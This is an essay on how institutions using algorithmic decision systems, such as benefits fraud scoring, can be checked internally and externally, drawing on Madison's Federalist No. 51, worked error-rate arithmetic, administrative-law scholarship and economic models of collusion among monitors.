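# Internal and External Checks on Institutions That Use Algorithmic Decision Systems

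## Algorithmic decision systems and what it means to check them

An algorithmic decision system is software that makes or shapes decisions about people. Benefits agencies use such systems to pick out claims for investigation, banks use them to score applicants for credit, and employers use them to sort job applications. The organization that uses the system is the deploying institution, and it has often bought the software from another company, the vendor. A check on the institution is a person or body that can stop or correct its use of the system. Internal checks include validation teams and officials who can refuse to sign off on the system, while external checks include auditors and courts. Having one officeholder restrain another is an old idea, familiar from the theory of the separation of powers, but software changes what has to be restrained and who knows enough to restrain it.

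### What counts as a system

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* uses one of the broader official definitions. It covers software that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The software can use any technique, including hand-written rules, regression, machine learning and generative AI, as long as it replaces or assists human judgement. A tool that estimates the probability of fraud in a transaction is in scope, and so is one that summarises a client's file for the officer who will decide. A spam filter is out of scope, as is a program that applies an age limit of 18 where a regulation plainly sets one.

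That last exclusion is justified only if the program applies the law correctly. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the software did little more than average people's incomes, and the debts it produced had no lawful basis. Simple rule-based programs therefore belong in the category as well as sophisticated ones.

In a system with fixed rules, people write every step, and the same input always gives the same output. Anyone with access can read the rules and compare them with the statute, though often nobody does. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) describes a Colorado benefits system that ran on more than 900 rules, none of which had gone through the public consultation normally required for new regulations under American law. The system ended the public health insurance of breast cancer patients by applying income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised.

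To produce a statistical score, developers fit a model to past cases, and the model then gives each new case a number, such as a probability of fraud. The number has no effect until somebody sets a threshold above which the institution acts. Because the score is a probability, some errors are certain, but it remains open how many there will be and who will bear them.

When an agency uses a language model to summarise files, the output is text, and there may be no score or threshold to check. The error may be a missing fact that the officer never learns to look for. Methods for checking scores are hard to apply to such output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the US bank regulators issued jointly, covers only statistical models. It excludes deterministic rule-based software and generative AI, which banks have to govern under their general risk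 procedures.

### Deciding, advising and the American inventory

Some systems make decisions alone, and others give an official a score, a recommendation or a summary. The Canadian directive applies to both, even when an officer makes the final decision. American federal policy requires special safeguards for a narrower set of uses. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, from OPM, the government's personnel office, quotes the policy's definition of a "high-impact" use as one whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, access to credit or jobs, or safety. A system that only informs an official may not meet that definition.

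Agencies have made use of that gap. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 federal lists and found 32 that had lost their higher-risk label, nine of them law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that whether output is the principal basis "can be really hard to tell", whereas it is much easier to establish whether a system is part of the process. She seems right, because whether a system advises or decides depends largely on what officials do with its output. If an official accepts every recommendation,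 the software is in effect making the decision.

Those federal lists also show roughly how much agencies use AI now. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, compiles them into a yearly inventory. The version updated on 13 April 2026 lists 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact (cited in Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*).

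Not all of the 3,611 reported AI use cases are systems that make decisions about people. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells agencies to include projects still in development and uses they have recently retired. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* puts the number deployed or on trial at 1,818. NASA accounts for 425 entries, most of them in research and development. The high-impact label is also broad. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) includes a call-centre voice bot among its examples from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has 215 of the 445 high-impact entries.

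The inventory is also incomplete. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not report to it, and other agencies withhold some uses from the public. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, counted 126 active uses at the federal tax agency in June 2025, of which 65 were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. The inventory covers AI, so rule-based programs like Colorado's may not appear in it.

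### What the institution chooses

A fraud score can affect people only after the deploying institution has chosen a purpose, the data, a threshold and a consequence. A benefits agency might search its records for people who claim too much, or for people who claim less than the law allows them. If it trains the model on past investigations, the scores will partly reflect whom investigators used to suspect. The agency also sets the score at which a claim is flagged, and decides whether a flag leads to a request for a payslip or an immediate stop on payments. For the claimant, this last choice is probably the most important of the four. Buying the system from a vendor can hide these choices but does not remove them, because the vendor's default settings become the agency's policy.

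Until 2016, a nurse visited disabled Arkansas residents at home to assess how much care they needed. That year the state's Department of Human Services, hoping to save money, hired a software company to automate the assessment. According to Calo and Citron, the new system cut an amputee's home care because he had "no foot problems", and officials later admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked. The software was at fault, but so was the department, because it had removed the nurse, who would have noticed the missing foot.

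The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022) treats the algorithm as one part of a "decision architecture" that also includes human review and the institution's other safeguards. The forum brings together four British regulators, including the data protection and financial authorities. Similarly, the Federal Reserve notes that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

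### One threshold and 100,000 claims

A hypothetical benefits agency uses a system to score 100,000 claims a year, of which 2,000 are fraudulent and 98,000 are honest. At the threshold the agency has chosen, the system catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones as suspect.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
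| Honest claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

Of 6,500 flags, 4,900 are wrong, so about three in four flagged people are innocent, even though the system wrongly flags only one in twenty honest claims.

The reason is that fraud is rare. There are 49 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so a small error rate among the honest outweighs a high success rate among the fraudulent. If *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent, *c* the share of fraud the system catches and *w* the share of honest claims it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

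$$\frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)w} = \frac{0.02 \times 0.8}{0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.25$$

The same software's flags would be right much more often where fraud is more common. If a tenth of 100,000 claims were fraudulent and the same two rates held, it would flag 8,000 claims correctly and 4,500 wrongly, so nearly two flags in three would be right. An agency that buys a system because of its results in another population may find that its flags are wrong more often than it expected.

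Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The system classifies 94.7% of the claims correctly (1,600 plus 93,100), but a system that never flagged anybody would score 98%. Moving the threshold does not solve the problem either, because a higher threshold flags fewer honest claimants but misses more fraud. For half the flags to be right while the system still caught 1,600 fraudulent claims, the share of honest claims wrongly flagged would have to fall from 5% to about 1.6%, which requires a better model or better data.

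An official who handles 500 claims a year with the same two error rates wrongly suspects about 25 people. The agency would need 200 such officials to process its claims, and their wrong flags would also total 4,900, so the software does not necessarily make more mistakes than they would. But the officials tend to make different mistakes. One may suspect a claimant whom another would have cleared, and a supervisor who compares their files can spot an official whose decisions differ from the others'. The software applies a single threshold, so it treats all similar claims the same way. If the model wrongly treats irregular earnings as a sign of fraud, it flags thousands of honest people who have them, and no colleague reaches a different result that could reveal the error.

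Uniformity also has an advantage, because one correction to the model can fix the error for everyone at once, which no training course for 200 officials could do. But someone has to notice the pattern first, which is hard when each of the 4,900 people sees only their own letter.

### Information, power and motive

To work as a check, a person or body needs information about what the system does, the power to stop or correct its use, and a motive to use that power. In the invented agency, these are split among different people. A wrongly flagged claimant has the motive, but knows about only one case and cannot change the threshold. The vendor's engineers may know the rate of wrong flags, but their employer wants to renew the contract. The head of the agency could switch the system off immediately, but may have seen only the 94.7% figure and has promised the minister savings. The agency could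 therefore still send the 4,900 letters even if all of these people were decent.

Bank supervisors have produced a similar list. In guidance issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical review of a model by people who can get it changed, and said this depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". Competence makes information usable, while incentives and influence correspond closely to motive and power. The Federal Reserve's 2026 replacement asks instead for expertise, independence and organisational standing. Replacing incentives with independence loses something, because independence removes a reason to keep quiet but doesn't motivate reviewers to object. A reviewer who owes the modelling team nothing may still find it easiest to approve the model.

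Transparency, a commonly proposed remedy, meets only the first condition. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of the safeguard information that OMB requires. Anyone who reads the inventory can see those gaps, but seeing them doesn't give the reader power to make an agency fill them. Caputo similarly argues that outsiders' ability to understand a government action is a precondition for accountability, not accountability itself.

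Accountability itself is closer to a check, and the two overlap, but either can occur without the other. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The prospect of being held to account can restrain an agency in advance. However, a parliamentary committee may question and censure the head of the agency without the threshold changing, and an official who refuses to send the 6,500 letters has checked the agency without calling anybody to account.

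Management control is the easiest of the three to mistake for a check, because it uses many of the same tools, such as testing, documentation and monitoring. Its purpose is to make staff and software serve the leaders' aims, whereas a check has to be able to act when those aims, or the leaders' indifference, are the problem. The Federal Reserve's guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and a bank could manage that risk very well while turning away creditworthy people whose lost business would barely affect its finances. Similarly, a benefits manager with a target for recovered money could run a tightly controlled system that still produces the 4,900 wrong flags.

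### Inside or outside, before or after

Internal checks are carried out by people within the institution that uses the system, and external checks by people outside it who do not answer to its leaders. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum observes that developers tend to know more about a system than the organisations that use it, and that those organisations usually know more than regulators or the people affected. Insiders have access to the records, but their careers are controlled by the leaders they may need to oppose. Outsiders are freer to object but have to request the records first.

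Checks also differ in whether they happen before or after the decision. Before launch, the agency could run the system on old claims whose outcomes it already knows, find the 5% rate, and change the threshold before the system harms any claimant. But that rate is an estimate and may not hold for next year's claimants. After launch, the agency has real results, but they are incomplete. Investigators open only the 6,500 flagged files, so the agency can learn about its wrong flags but will learn little about the 400 frauds it missed unless it also examines a random sample of the other 93,500.

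After a system flags a claimant, a caseworker can still review the file before the agency decides whether to stop payments. If the caseworker finds the claimant honest, the claimant loses nothing. An appeal tribunal that reaches the same conclusion eight months later can order the agency to pay what it withheld, but by then the claimant may have fallen behind on the rent.

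## Madison's argument for controlling first the governed and then the government

The classic argument for giving officials both the power and a motive to stop one another appeared in a New York newspaper in February 1788, while the American states were deciding whether to ratify a new federal constitution. It was published under the pen name Publius, and Alexander Hamilton and James Madison both claimed to have written it. Madison is the more likely author, according to the notes to *The Federalist No. 51* in the US National Archives' Founders Online edition.

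In Federalist No. 47, Madison called the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", a view he shared with the French jurist Montesquieu. He argued in No. 48 that a constitution could not prevent this merely by writing down the limits of each branch's powers, and in No. 51 he explained what else is necessary.

### The premises

Madison starts from the premise that people need governing because they are not angels. A government must therefore be able to control the people under it, and the problem of controlling the government arises only after that. The same premise applies to the hypothetical benefits agency, which receives 2,000 fraudulent claims among its 100,000 a year. If it could find none of them, it would lose money and, before long, public support. But the premise justifies only some control over claimants, and doesn't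 show that the agency should stop payments to 6,500 people to catch 1,600.

Madison argues that the people who govern are not angels either. Even if most officials are conscientious, his argument holds because nobody knows in advance which ones will abuse their power. The case for checking algorithmic systems requires even less, because decent officials can send out incorrect letters too. Constant suspicion may still make officials defensive, as Caputo suggests in describing American agencies that draft their reasons to survive a lawsuit rather than to inform the public.

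Madison says elections are the main control on a government, but experience shows that they are not enough. He doesn't describe that experience here, but one problem is that voters get one choice every few years about everything a government does, and hardly any of them have heard of a benefits agency's threshold for flagging suspected fraud. Later in the same essay, Madison warns that a majority may use the government against a minority. People flagged for suspected fraud are a small and unpopular minority, so voters might even reward a minister who lowers the threshold.

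The US Supreme Court argued over this premise again in June 2026, when it held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect the heads of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the president. According to Caputo, the majority reasoned that voters would then know whom to blame when officials used power badly. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but wrote that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing".

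Madison concludes that a constitution should divide power among several offices and give each officeholder both the means and a personal motive to resist the others. The means include a veto and a secure income. A judge whose salary the legislature can cut is not truly independent of it. The motive comes from tying people's own interests to their office. A senator who enjoys influence will defend the Senate's powers because that influence depends on them. Madison writes that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition," and he intends the arrangement to work even if no officeholder is especially virtuous.

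### Separating functions and blocking decisions

Lawyers often use "separation of powers" and "checks and balances" interchangeably. Waldron (2013) distinguishes them in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*. Separating powers means giving lawmaking, administration and judging to different bodies because they are different jobs. Under checks and balances, one body can block another's act or must agree to it. An agency could have either without the other. Two managers who must both sign every fraud letter check each other, although they do the same job. A policy unit that writes the fraud rules and a panel that applies them do different jobs, even if neither can veto the other.

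Two managers with the same job would be enough to stop either from acting alone, but Waldron thinks there is a further reason to separate the jobs. He thinks Montesquieu mostly offered tautologies instead of a reason, and he finds a better argument in John Locke. Lawmakers who must live under their own laws have a reason to keep them bearable, but they lose that reason if they can also decide whom the laws are applied to, because they will exempt themselves. Locke's safeguard is weak in a benefits agency even when the jobs are separate, because the people who set a fraud threshold seldom claim benefits.

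Waldron's own reason for separating powers is that the state treats people with more respect when it acts in stages. Before the state acts against someone, one institution should make a general rule, and another should determine that the rule applies to that person. Scoring software can combine these stages. When an analyst lowers a threshold from 0.7 to 0.6, the agency adopts a new general rule and simultaneously makes thousands of individual decisions under it. To separate the stages again, the agency would need one group to approve the threshold and another to decide each claimant's case.

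### Party loyalty and paralysis

Madison's mechanism depends on officeholders identifying with their office. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes disputed that they do in a 2006 article, "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", which NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves—Even Before Publication* describes as a challenge to orthodoxy. They argued that politicians compete as members of parties, so when the president's party also controls Congress, its legislators usually gain more by helping the president than by defending Congress. Waldron accepts that such collusion can undermine the separation of powers even when the powers are formally in different hands.

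New America's 2018 opinion piece, *There is no separation of powers without divided government*, goes further, arguing that Congress's notable confrontations with presidents, including Watergate, came when the other party held Congress. It treats the courts as a partial exception, though it expects judges to divide along party lines too. But Elinson's *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* (2023) points out that parties also fight among themselves. An earlier draft by Elinson, *The Merits of Faction*, says a divided party can block its own president's programme even when it controls both branches. So officeholders do resist one another, but often out of loyalties that the constitution didn't create and can't guarantee.

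Inside an agency or a firm, the closest thing to a party is probably the project. Suppose the head of model testing and the head of development have separate offices and staff, but both get a bonus if the system launches by June. They check each other on the organisation chart, but in practice they belong to the same party, and restructuring their offices won't change that as long as both can earn the bonus.

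The other standard objection is that divided power leads to paralysis. Pildes later argued, in *The Decline of American Government*, that the US government shutdown and near default came partly from fragmentation within the parties, whose leaders could no longer hold their members to a deal. As an example from administration, Caputo cites a recent revision of the American air-quality standard for fine particles. Changing one number took three years, while the agency processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble.

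Delay can also do harm. A testing team that can block any change to a fraud model can stop a bad new version, but it can also keep a bad old version running while it studies the repair. For the 4,900 honest people whom the hypothetical system flags each year, a veto that delays the repair is worse than no veto. An institution therefore has to decide what happens while its officials disagree, and for a system that can cut off people's income, the safer default is usually to suspend the cut-offs. Madison was wary of an absolute veto because he thought a president might lack the nerve to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

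### From a state to an agency or a firm

Madison thought his principle applied well beyond constitutions. He saw it in "private as well as public" affairs, and said it was especially visible in subordinate offices, where posts are usually meant to check one another. A bank follows the same principle when it has different staff approve payments and make them.

Two of Madison's conditions are harder to reproduce, and one is the election. A public agency answers to voters indirectly, through ministers, but a private employer has no electorate. Its shareholders choose the board, and they have little reason to care about applicants whom a screening system wrongly rejects. Unhappy customers can take their business elsewhere, which restrains some firms. A rejected applicant can also go to another employer, but gains little if that employer uses the same vendor's software. Madison called divided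 offices "auxiliary precautions" because the people were the primary control. Outsiders have no such control over a firm, so they depend more on the auxiliary precautions.

The other condition is that no office can abolish its rivals. A president can't dissolve the Senate, but the head of an agency can usually merge the testing team into the development team, or appoint a more agreeable person to lead it. Madison wanted members of each branch to have as little say as possible in choosing members of the others, and in a hierarchy the same few leaders choose nearly everyone. He did make an exception for judges, which may be the most useful part of the essay for an organisation of this kind. Judges need special qualifications, so somebody competent must select them, and because they then hold office permanently they soon stop feeling dependent on whoever did. A chief model tester whom the agency's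 head appoints but can't remove would be in a similar position. (The legal scholar Jon Michaels finds a comparable rivalry already at work between political appointees and tenured civil servants.)

Even so, an agency that can redraw its own divisions can't rely on them alone. In *Constitutionalism and Publius' Critique of Popular Government*, Silver (2024) finds the same view of republics in the Federalist essays. On his reading, Publius didn't believe that separating functions could by itself stop people from judging in their own cause, and wanted a higher law that ordinary majorities and officials couldn't alter, guarded by independent judges. A statute can serve as that higher law for an agency, as long as someone outside the agency enforces it, and legislation on lending or employment would do the same for a firm.

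Madison also wrote of internal and external controls, but he meant controls within the government as a whole and controls by the people. A court that rules against a benefits agency is an internal control in his sense, even though it is external to the agency.

### Two ways of controlling the governed

In an institution that uses algorithms, "the governed" can mean two groups of people, the more obvious being the public. Officials who each handle 500 claims a year can look closely at only a few, but software can score all of a department's 100,000 claims every night, which makes it easy to suspect many more people. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, report that a British fraud-detection system wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims. Officials opening each file by hand would have struggled to flag that many by mistake.

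The other group is the institution's own caseworkers. Political scientists call such staff street-level bureaucrats because they settle in practice how the rules apply to each person. Bovens and Stavros Zouridis have described a shift from street-level to system-level bureaucracy, in which much of that discretion passes to the people who design the system. Before the shift, a head office that wanted 200 caseworkers to treat irregular earnings as suspicious had to persuade them. Some would have misunderstood the instruction, others would have quietly ignored it, and one might have told a journalist. This was an unintended check on cruel or unlawful policies, because they needed many people's cooperation, though prejudiced caseworkers could ignore good instructions just as easily. Scoring software may allow a head office to carry out such a policy by changing one setting.

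Caputo sees an opportunity in the same centralisation, because a court that orders one change to an algorithm alters every later case. He is right, but centralisation is just as convenient for a minister who wants a quick change. Whether it helps claimants depends on who can change the algorithm and who finds out when it has been changed.

Madison held that the means of defence should be "commensurate to the danger of attack". An agency that automates its decisions gains power, so by that standard it needs stronger safeguards than it had before, even if its officials are no worse than their predecessors.

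Head office's tighter hold over caseworkers could be a gain for democracy, because voters elected the minister, the minister sets the policy, and software finally makes the bureaucracy carry it out. This argument is fair when the minister understands what the software does, but in the Arkansas home-care case, the officials in charge admitted in court that they did not understand it.

### A perfectly accurate algorithm

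Suppose the hypothetical agency's system never makes a mistake, flagging all 2,000 fraudulent claims and none of the 98,000 honest ones. Much of the usual argument for checks would no longer apply, because it is about errors. A caseworker who reviewed each flag could only do harm, by letting off someone guilty. Sampling the unflagged claims would be unnecessary, and an appeal on the facts would always fail.

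But the system is accurate only relative to a definition of fraud. Suppose 6,000 of the honest claimants reported a change in their earnings a few weeks late. If head office decides that late reporting counts as fraud, the system will flag 8,000 people instead of 2,000, and its accuracy will still be 100%. None of the 6,000 can say the system made an error, though they might reasonably ask who changed the definition and by what right.

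Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe a real case with the same structure. An American health-care algorithm used spending on patients as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients in the past, so the system underestimated their needs. A model that predicted spending perfectly would have had the same fault.

Accuracy also does not settle what the agency should use the system for, what consequences should follow from its results, or who may change its purpose later. A new minister might use the system to find people who organised a protest. A perfect system would find all of them, including those a clumsy one would miss, so here accuracy makes checks more important.

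Perfect enforcement can change a law's effect without anyone amending it. A legislature that sets a harsh penalty for undeclared income may be assuming that inspectors will catch the worst offenders and overlook a birthday gift from a grandmother. Once software catches everybody, the same law is much harsher, and somebody other than the agency ought to decide whether the legislature wanted that.

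Even a claim that the system is perfect needs to be checked. Outsiders would have only the agency's word for it until someone with access to the records and no stake in the result had tested the system. They would need a new test whenever the benefit rules or the claimants' circumstances changed.

A claimant may still need a hearing even if the facts are certain and the hearing seems a needless expense. For example, a woman may agree that she reported her earnings two weeks late but want to argue that she was in hospital at the time, and that this should not count as fraud. Her dispute is about the rule and the penalty, so the system's accuracy cannot settle it.

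Madison accepted that a government of angels would need no controls, and a system that also chose the right purposes would be the equivalent. But people have no shared test for recognising such a system, because they disagree about how much hardship is worth causing to recover a given sum of money. Caputo reaches a similar conclusion from administrative law. He argues that choices between competing values need democratic approval, which no technical system can supply, however capable.

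### Caputo's capability-accountability trap

In his 2026 article, Caputo recasts Madison's two steps as a trade-off he calls the "capability-accountability trap". Capability is a government's ability to process information, coordinate and act on the scale its problems demand. Accountability covers both democratic control and obeying the law. A government needs expert agencies to handle complicated technology, but the more expert they become, the less courts, legislators and voters can follow what the agencies do.

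He dates the American version to 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railways. Judges couldn't assess the commission's economics and voters couldn't remove its members, so the courts examined whether the agency had held hearings, kept a record and relied on sufficient evidence, and left the substance largely to the experts. Later generations added more procedures for the same reason, until the procedures became hard to follow. "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," Justice John Paul Stevens admitted in the 1980s, when faced with a technical dispute about pollution.

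Madison gave rival officials the means and motives to check one another but largely assumed they would understand each other's work. Caputo examines what happens when they don't, and argues that AI could ease this problem by making that work easier to understand. A legislator's assistant could question a long technical record in ordinary language and learn which assumptions drive its conclusion. Software could examine every decision an agency makes, whereas human auditors can review only a sample.

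For this to work, the resources needed for oversight have to grow more slowly than the complexity of what is overseen. Caputo thinks they will, since checking an answer generally takes less work than producing it, and an agency can reuse a well-designed audit across many cases. He says he would be wrong if the resources needed for audits rose in proportion to the complexity of the models, and his proposed legal reforms would then become one more layer of procedure.

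He concedes that systems can invent plausible reasons that played no part in a decision, and that officials may approve their recommendations without scrutiny. He also accepts that agencies might bias the tools that explain their proposals to the public, or use an algorithm to hide a political choice, and that vendors could gain power over the agencies that depend on them. Finally, he grants that AI cannot make legislators supervise an agency if they would rather not know what it is doing.

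By Madison's standards the last concession is the most damaging, because cheap analysis gives overseers neither means nor motive. Caputo's cost argument also has a problem, because agencies will have the same tools as their overseers and may produce complicated justifications as fast as anyone can understand them. If both sides use the same vendor's model, the overseer may share the agency's blind spots, and someone will also have to check the overseer's software. Caputo's forecast could still be right. He has named the measurement that would settle it, so agencies that audit their systems could start by publishing what the audits cost.

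### AI as a fourth actor

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues extend Madison's design. They describe society as a balance between people, the state and enterprises, and propose treating some AI systems as a fourth actor. Under their test, a system qualifies when others must organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and can't easily bypass or override it. They compare such systems to corporations, which the law came to treat as actors for practical reasons. They don't claim that the systems are conscious or should be legal persons.

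The paper then lists how each actor can restrain the others. People can refuse to adopt a system, the state can ban it or require a way to switch it off, and companies can limit its capabilities. The paper derives what it calls a "Madisonian architecture" from these restraints. Some of its checks are local, such as a community's right to veto a system after an impact assessment, and authority for AI decisions that expires unless someone renews it. Others are central, including oversight bodies that can compel evidence and a list of decisions that AI may never make.

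The test captures something about the caseworker who can't override a score, but AI fits poorly into the central mechanism of Madison's theory. His officeholders resist encroachment because they have something to lose, and a fraud-scoring model has no salary, reputation or powers of its own to protect. In the list of mutual restraints, the entries for AI include manipulating prices and spreading misinformation, which are harms rather than checks on abuse of power.

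Some of the article's own examples also count against it. When a British algorithm marked down school-leavers from disadvantaged schools in 2020, the public protested and the government dropped the algorithm. Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that penalised CVs containing the word "women's". Neither system could prevent its own withdrawal, and in both cases people who can be named decided to use the system and to stop using it.

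Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge that AI's authority is borrowed from the people and institutions that rely on it. They warn that their design could decay into "governance theater", with many committees and few decisions. They also leave open who should answer when AI causes harm. This is a serious gap, because an agency that has cut off someone's benefits would find it convenient to blame another actor. However, most of their specific proposals don't depend on treating AI as a fourth actor. For example, a legislature could have an agency's permission to use a fraud model expire after two years and require the agency's head to request renewal in person.

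## Who checks the checkers

A legislature can check an agency by making its head ask permission to keep using a fraud model, but the committee that hears the request may be lazy, badly informed or friendly with the agency. Validators, auditors and judges can fail in the same ways. If everyone with power needs a watcher, then every watcher needs one too, and the chain never ends, a problem philosophers call an infinite regress.

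The most famous statement of this problem is a line by the Roman poet Juvenal, *quis custodiet ipsos custodes?*, or "who will guard the guards themselves?" It comes from his sixth satire, a long and hostile poem about wives rather than government. Friends advise a husband to lock his wife in, and Juvenal answers that a cunning wife will start by winning over the guards. Economists have closely studied how the people under guard win over their guards.

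Plato had been more hopeful about five centuries earlier. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) recalls a passage of the *Republic* in which Socrates' companion Glaucon agrees that a city's guardians may not get drunk, because it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Hurwicz thinks a glance at the newspapers shows that guardians do need oversight, and asks whether it can work.

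Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency has caseworkers review all 6,500 of its fraud flags. A supervisor rechecks one review in ten, an inspector rechecks a tenth of the supervisor's work, and so on upwards. However many levels the agency adds, the total never exceeds about 7,222 checks. Sampling therefore lets the agency add levels with little extra work, which eases Hurwicz's worry that a society might run out of guards. But nobody rechecks the last inspector, who therefore loses nothing by skipping the work. A supervisor who realises this can skip the work too, and by the same reasoning so can the caseworkers.

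### Honest officials, voters and ambitious prosecutors

Economists often describe an institution as a game and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Some conclude that rules with such an equilibrium enforce themselves, but Hurwicz disagrees because the calculation usually leaves out moves that break the rules. A caseworker, for example, can tick the "reviewed" box without opening the file. On his account, enforcement succeeds when forbidden moves like this are less attractive than permitted ones.

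A device can sometimes enforce a rule without a human guard. Hurwicz mentions car parks that slash the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit. An agency's software could similarly block a letter until a reviewer has opened the file, but the reviewer might not read it, and somebody can always rewrite the software.

Hurwicz puts more weight on people he calls "intervenors", whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power or standing to discourage it in others. One intervenor high in the chain of checkers can end the regress, because the people below have someone to fear. He thinks such people exist but are rare, and that well-run societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them. This assumes that whoever makes the appointments can recognise honesty and wants it. Honesty also isn't enough for checking a technical system, since an inspector who doesn't understand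 the fraud model may approve it in good faith.

Self-interest can also end the regress if somebody gains by exposing wrongdoing. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Senior judicial officials set up a sting and had the corrupt members arrested. The officials may have acted out of self-interest, since the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame. Voters can similarly remove elected supervisors who tolerate corruption.

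Both cases depend on checkers being rewarded for what they expose. A prosecutor who jails bribe-takers can expect favourable headlines, but an inspector who finds that supervisors are approving wrong fraud flags without proper review may get none, especially if the public dislikes the claimants.

### Buying a watcher's silence

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole analysed a hierarchy with three members: a principal who owns the organisation, an agent who does the work and a supervisor who reports on the agent. The agent may be willing to pay the supervisor to hide evidence. To prevent such a deal, the principal has to make an honest report worth at least as much to the supervisor as silence is to the agent. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) cites Tirole for the "collusion-proofness principle", under which the best design removes the profit from such deals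 instead of tolerating them.

Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, gives a version that includes the danger of speaking up. If *R* is the watcher's reward for reporting, *P* the penalty the report brings on the accused, *a* the chance that someone later falsely accuses the watcher, and *F* the penalty for that, then honesty requires

$$R \ge P + aF$$

Suppose a vendor would lose $200,000 if an outside tester reported a fault in its software, and the tester runs a 10% risk of a false accusation costing $50,000. The vendor would pay a bribe of up to $200,000 to prevent the report, so the reward for reporting must be at least $205,000. The bribe could be a promise of future work instead of cash. A tester on a flat fee who hopes for such work has a reason to find few faults. In a field experiment in India, auditors reported more truthfully once the firms they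 audited no longer chose and paid them.

Large rewards also tempt a watcher to make accusations without investigating. The next watcher up must be able to punish this with a penalty that outweighs the reward. But a larger penalty makes the next watcher's silence more valuable, so that watcher needs a larger reward still. Strulovici proves that no fixed ceiling on rewards allows honest investigation if the watchers have no ethical motives, neighbours in the chain can bribe each other, and investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing. He concludes that institutions need some people who behave ethically, like Hurwicz's intervenors.

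This is a worst case, and most real inspectors have some conscience. In Strulovici's basic model, a watcher who reports finding nothing also escapes further scrutiny. He sketches an extension in which someone examines every watcher, but his proof then also assumes that investigations catch wrongdoing less than half the time. He doesn't show that honest monitoring becomes possible above that rate. Still, an agency might gain more from reliable logs of who opened which file, and for how long, than from another level of inspectors.

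Arranging the watchers in a circle leaves no unwatched person at the top. In Hurwicz's example, guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. A benefits agency could have its Leeds office recheck York's reviews, York recheck Hull's, and Hull recheck Leeds's. Hurwicz says the circle works if being watched makes people truthful, which is a large assumption. Strulovici objects that each guard has indirect power over his own watcher, so the guards can easily agree to be lenient with one another, in which case all three offices would report excellent results.

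Such a bargain is harder to make when the circle of checkers includes more people. The police guard the voters, who can dismiss the politicians supervising the police, and millions of voters can't make a secret deal with anyone. Madison's rival branches are few enough to bargain, so he relied on their having different interests. In the agency, the 4,900 wrongly flagged claimants are hard to buy off because there are so many of them and they have every reason to complain, but each knows about only one case.

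### Splitting the supervisor

Bribery is simpler when one person can guarantee silence. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that dividing regulatory tasks among several regulators can reduce the threat of capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. The model assumes that all the regulators are self-interested, so the result doesn't depend on finding an honest one.

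Hiriart and colleagues describe the mechanism as "Chinese walls". Each regulator knows something the others don't, which makes private bargains with the firm less efficient. For example, an agency could let one tester see a vendor's error rates and another see claimants' complaints. Neither tester could guarantee the vendor a favorable finding in return for a bribe, because the other's report might still reveal the fault.

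Hiriart and colleagues model a system in which one body inspects a firm before an accident and another investigates afterwards. An inspector who takes a bribe runs the risk that the investigator may uncover both the firm's negligence and the payment. A single body with both jobs deals with the firm for longer and has more chances to collect bribes, so corrupt deals are easier to arrange. Canada's Department of Transport set aviation safety standards, licensed the airlines and investigated their accidents until the government created a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board. By contrast, the US Department of Energy combined enforcement work from two safety offices, and Hiriart and colleagues doubt, based on their model, that this was wise.

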